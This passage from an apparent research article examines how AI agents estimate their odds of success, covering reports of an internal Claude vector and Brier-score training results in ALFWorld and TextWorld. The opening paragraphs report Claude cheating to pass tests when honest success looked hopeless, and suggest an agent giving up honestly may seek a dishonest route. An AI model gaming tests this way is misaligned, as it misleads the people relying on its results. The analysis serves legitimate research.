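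The vector isn't an estimate of the odds. A companion post, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that it also rose when Claude noticed how much of its token budget it had used, and cautions that the findings don't show whether models feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't ask Claude for its odds, so it is unknown whether its estimate fell as the vector rose. Claude's answer would also depend on which odds it was asked about, because it had a good chance of passing the tests by cheating but almost no chance of meeting the requirements honestly. An agent that correctly gives up on an honest solution may look for a dishonest one instead of stopping.

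*Emotion Probes*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same rise through repeated failures and the same drop when the model settles on a shortcut. The card also reports testers' impression that earlier models would acknowledge a mistaken pattern and immediately repeat it, while Mythos Preview followed through.

### Training on outcomes

Training can improve the odds that an agent states without anyone reading its hidden states. The flight-recommendation training described earlier worked best with an ideal forecaster to copy, but Hathidara's method needs only the outcomes of runs. At every step, the agent states its odds c as a number between 0 and 1. When the run ends, Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each step earns a reward based on the Brier score:

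reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is:

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent controls only the last term, which is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. The agent therefore gets the highest reward by stating the true probability. The table shows this for a run with a 20% chance of success.

| Stated odds | Reward if the run succeeds | Reward if it fails | Average reward |
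|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The reward has to square the distance between c and Y. If it were 1 minus the plain distance, the best answer here would be 0%, and an agent would learn to give only extreme odds. Hathidara tried the unsquared version on recorded WebShop runs, and its AUROC of 0.84 was close to the 0.86 for the Brier reward. But AUROC doesn't measure how accurate the odds themselves are.

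In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B acted live in ALFWorld. In each of 120 training rounds, it tried four tasks six times each, and training favored responses that scored above the average for their task. The reward also depended on whether the run succeeded. Hathidara trained four versions of the agent with slightly different rewards.

| | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
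| Mean stated odds, all steps | 47.5% | 8% to 16% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| AUROC within the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

Much of the fall in calibration error, from 0.42 to below 0.12, came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara notes. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, partly because failed runs go on longer. An agent that always answered 5.7% would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, about as good as the trained agents' scores. Over the first three steps, where the base rate was 20%, the trained agents did slightly better than a constant answer would. Their Brier scores were 0.137 to 0.157, compared with 0.161 for the constant answer.

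Some of the remaining error probably came from the reward. One version added a bonus that was largest at 50%, to keep the agent from answering only 0% or 100%. With that bonus, the answer with the highest expected reward is (p + 0.2)/1.4, where p is the true chance of success. When p is 5.7%, that answer is 18%, about 13 points too high. This version's actual calibration error was 0.115.

Beyond the base rate, the trained agents learned to recognize hard tasks from the first step. They gave their first-step odds before seeing the result of any action, so those odds can't have been a response to failures. When Hathidara compared runs of the same task at the first step, AUROC was no better than chance. The training method helps explain this, because if all six runs of a task fail, the reward favors low odds at every step of every run, including the first step, and gives no information about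 what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

In TextWorld, the text adventure games, training did help separate good and bad runs of the same task. AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but Hathidara found no gain over the whole run.

Recognizing hard tasks would help an agent stop sooner even if it got no better at revising its odds. In the earlier search-tool example, an agent with good reason to start 50% sure that the tool works, instead of 80%, should stop after three failures instead of five. But Hathidara's trained agents succeeded on about as many ALFWorld tasks as before. Their reward gave no credit for stopping early, so a harness would have to act on the better odds.

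There is no sign that this training taught the agents to revise their odds after a failure. When Hathidara compared runs of the same task at the same step, training changed AUROC by −0.03 to +0.05, and no change was statistically significant. A trained agent could still lower its odds during a run, but perhaps only because it has learned that long runs usually fail.

Hathidara suggests training that contrasts attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a separate predictor this way, but its within-task AUROC reached only 0.55 by the fifth turn, so the early turns may offer little to learn from. Training on the steps just after failed attempts, late enough for successful and unsuccessful runs to differ, would teach revision more directly.
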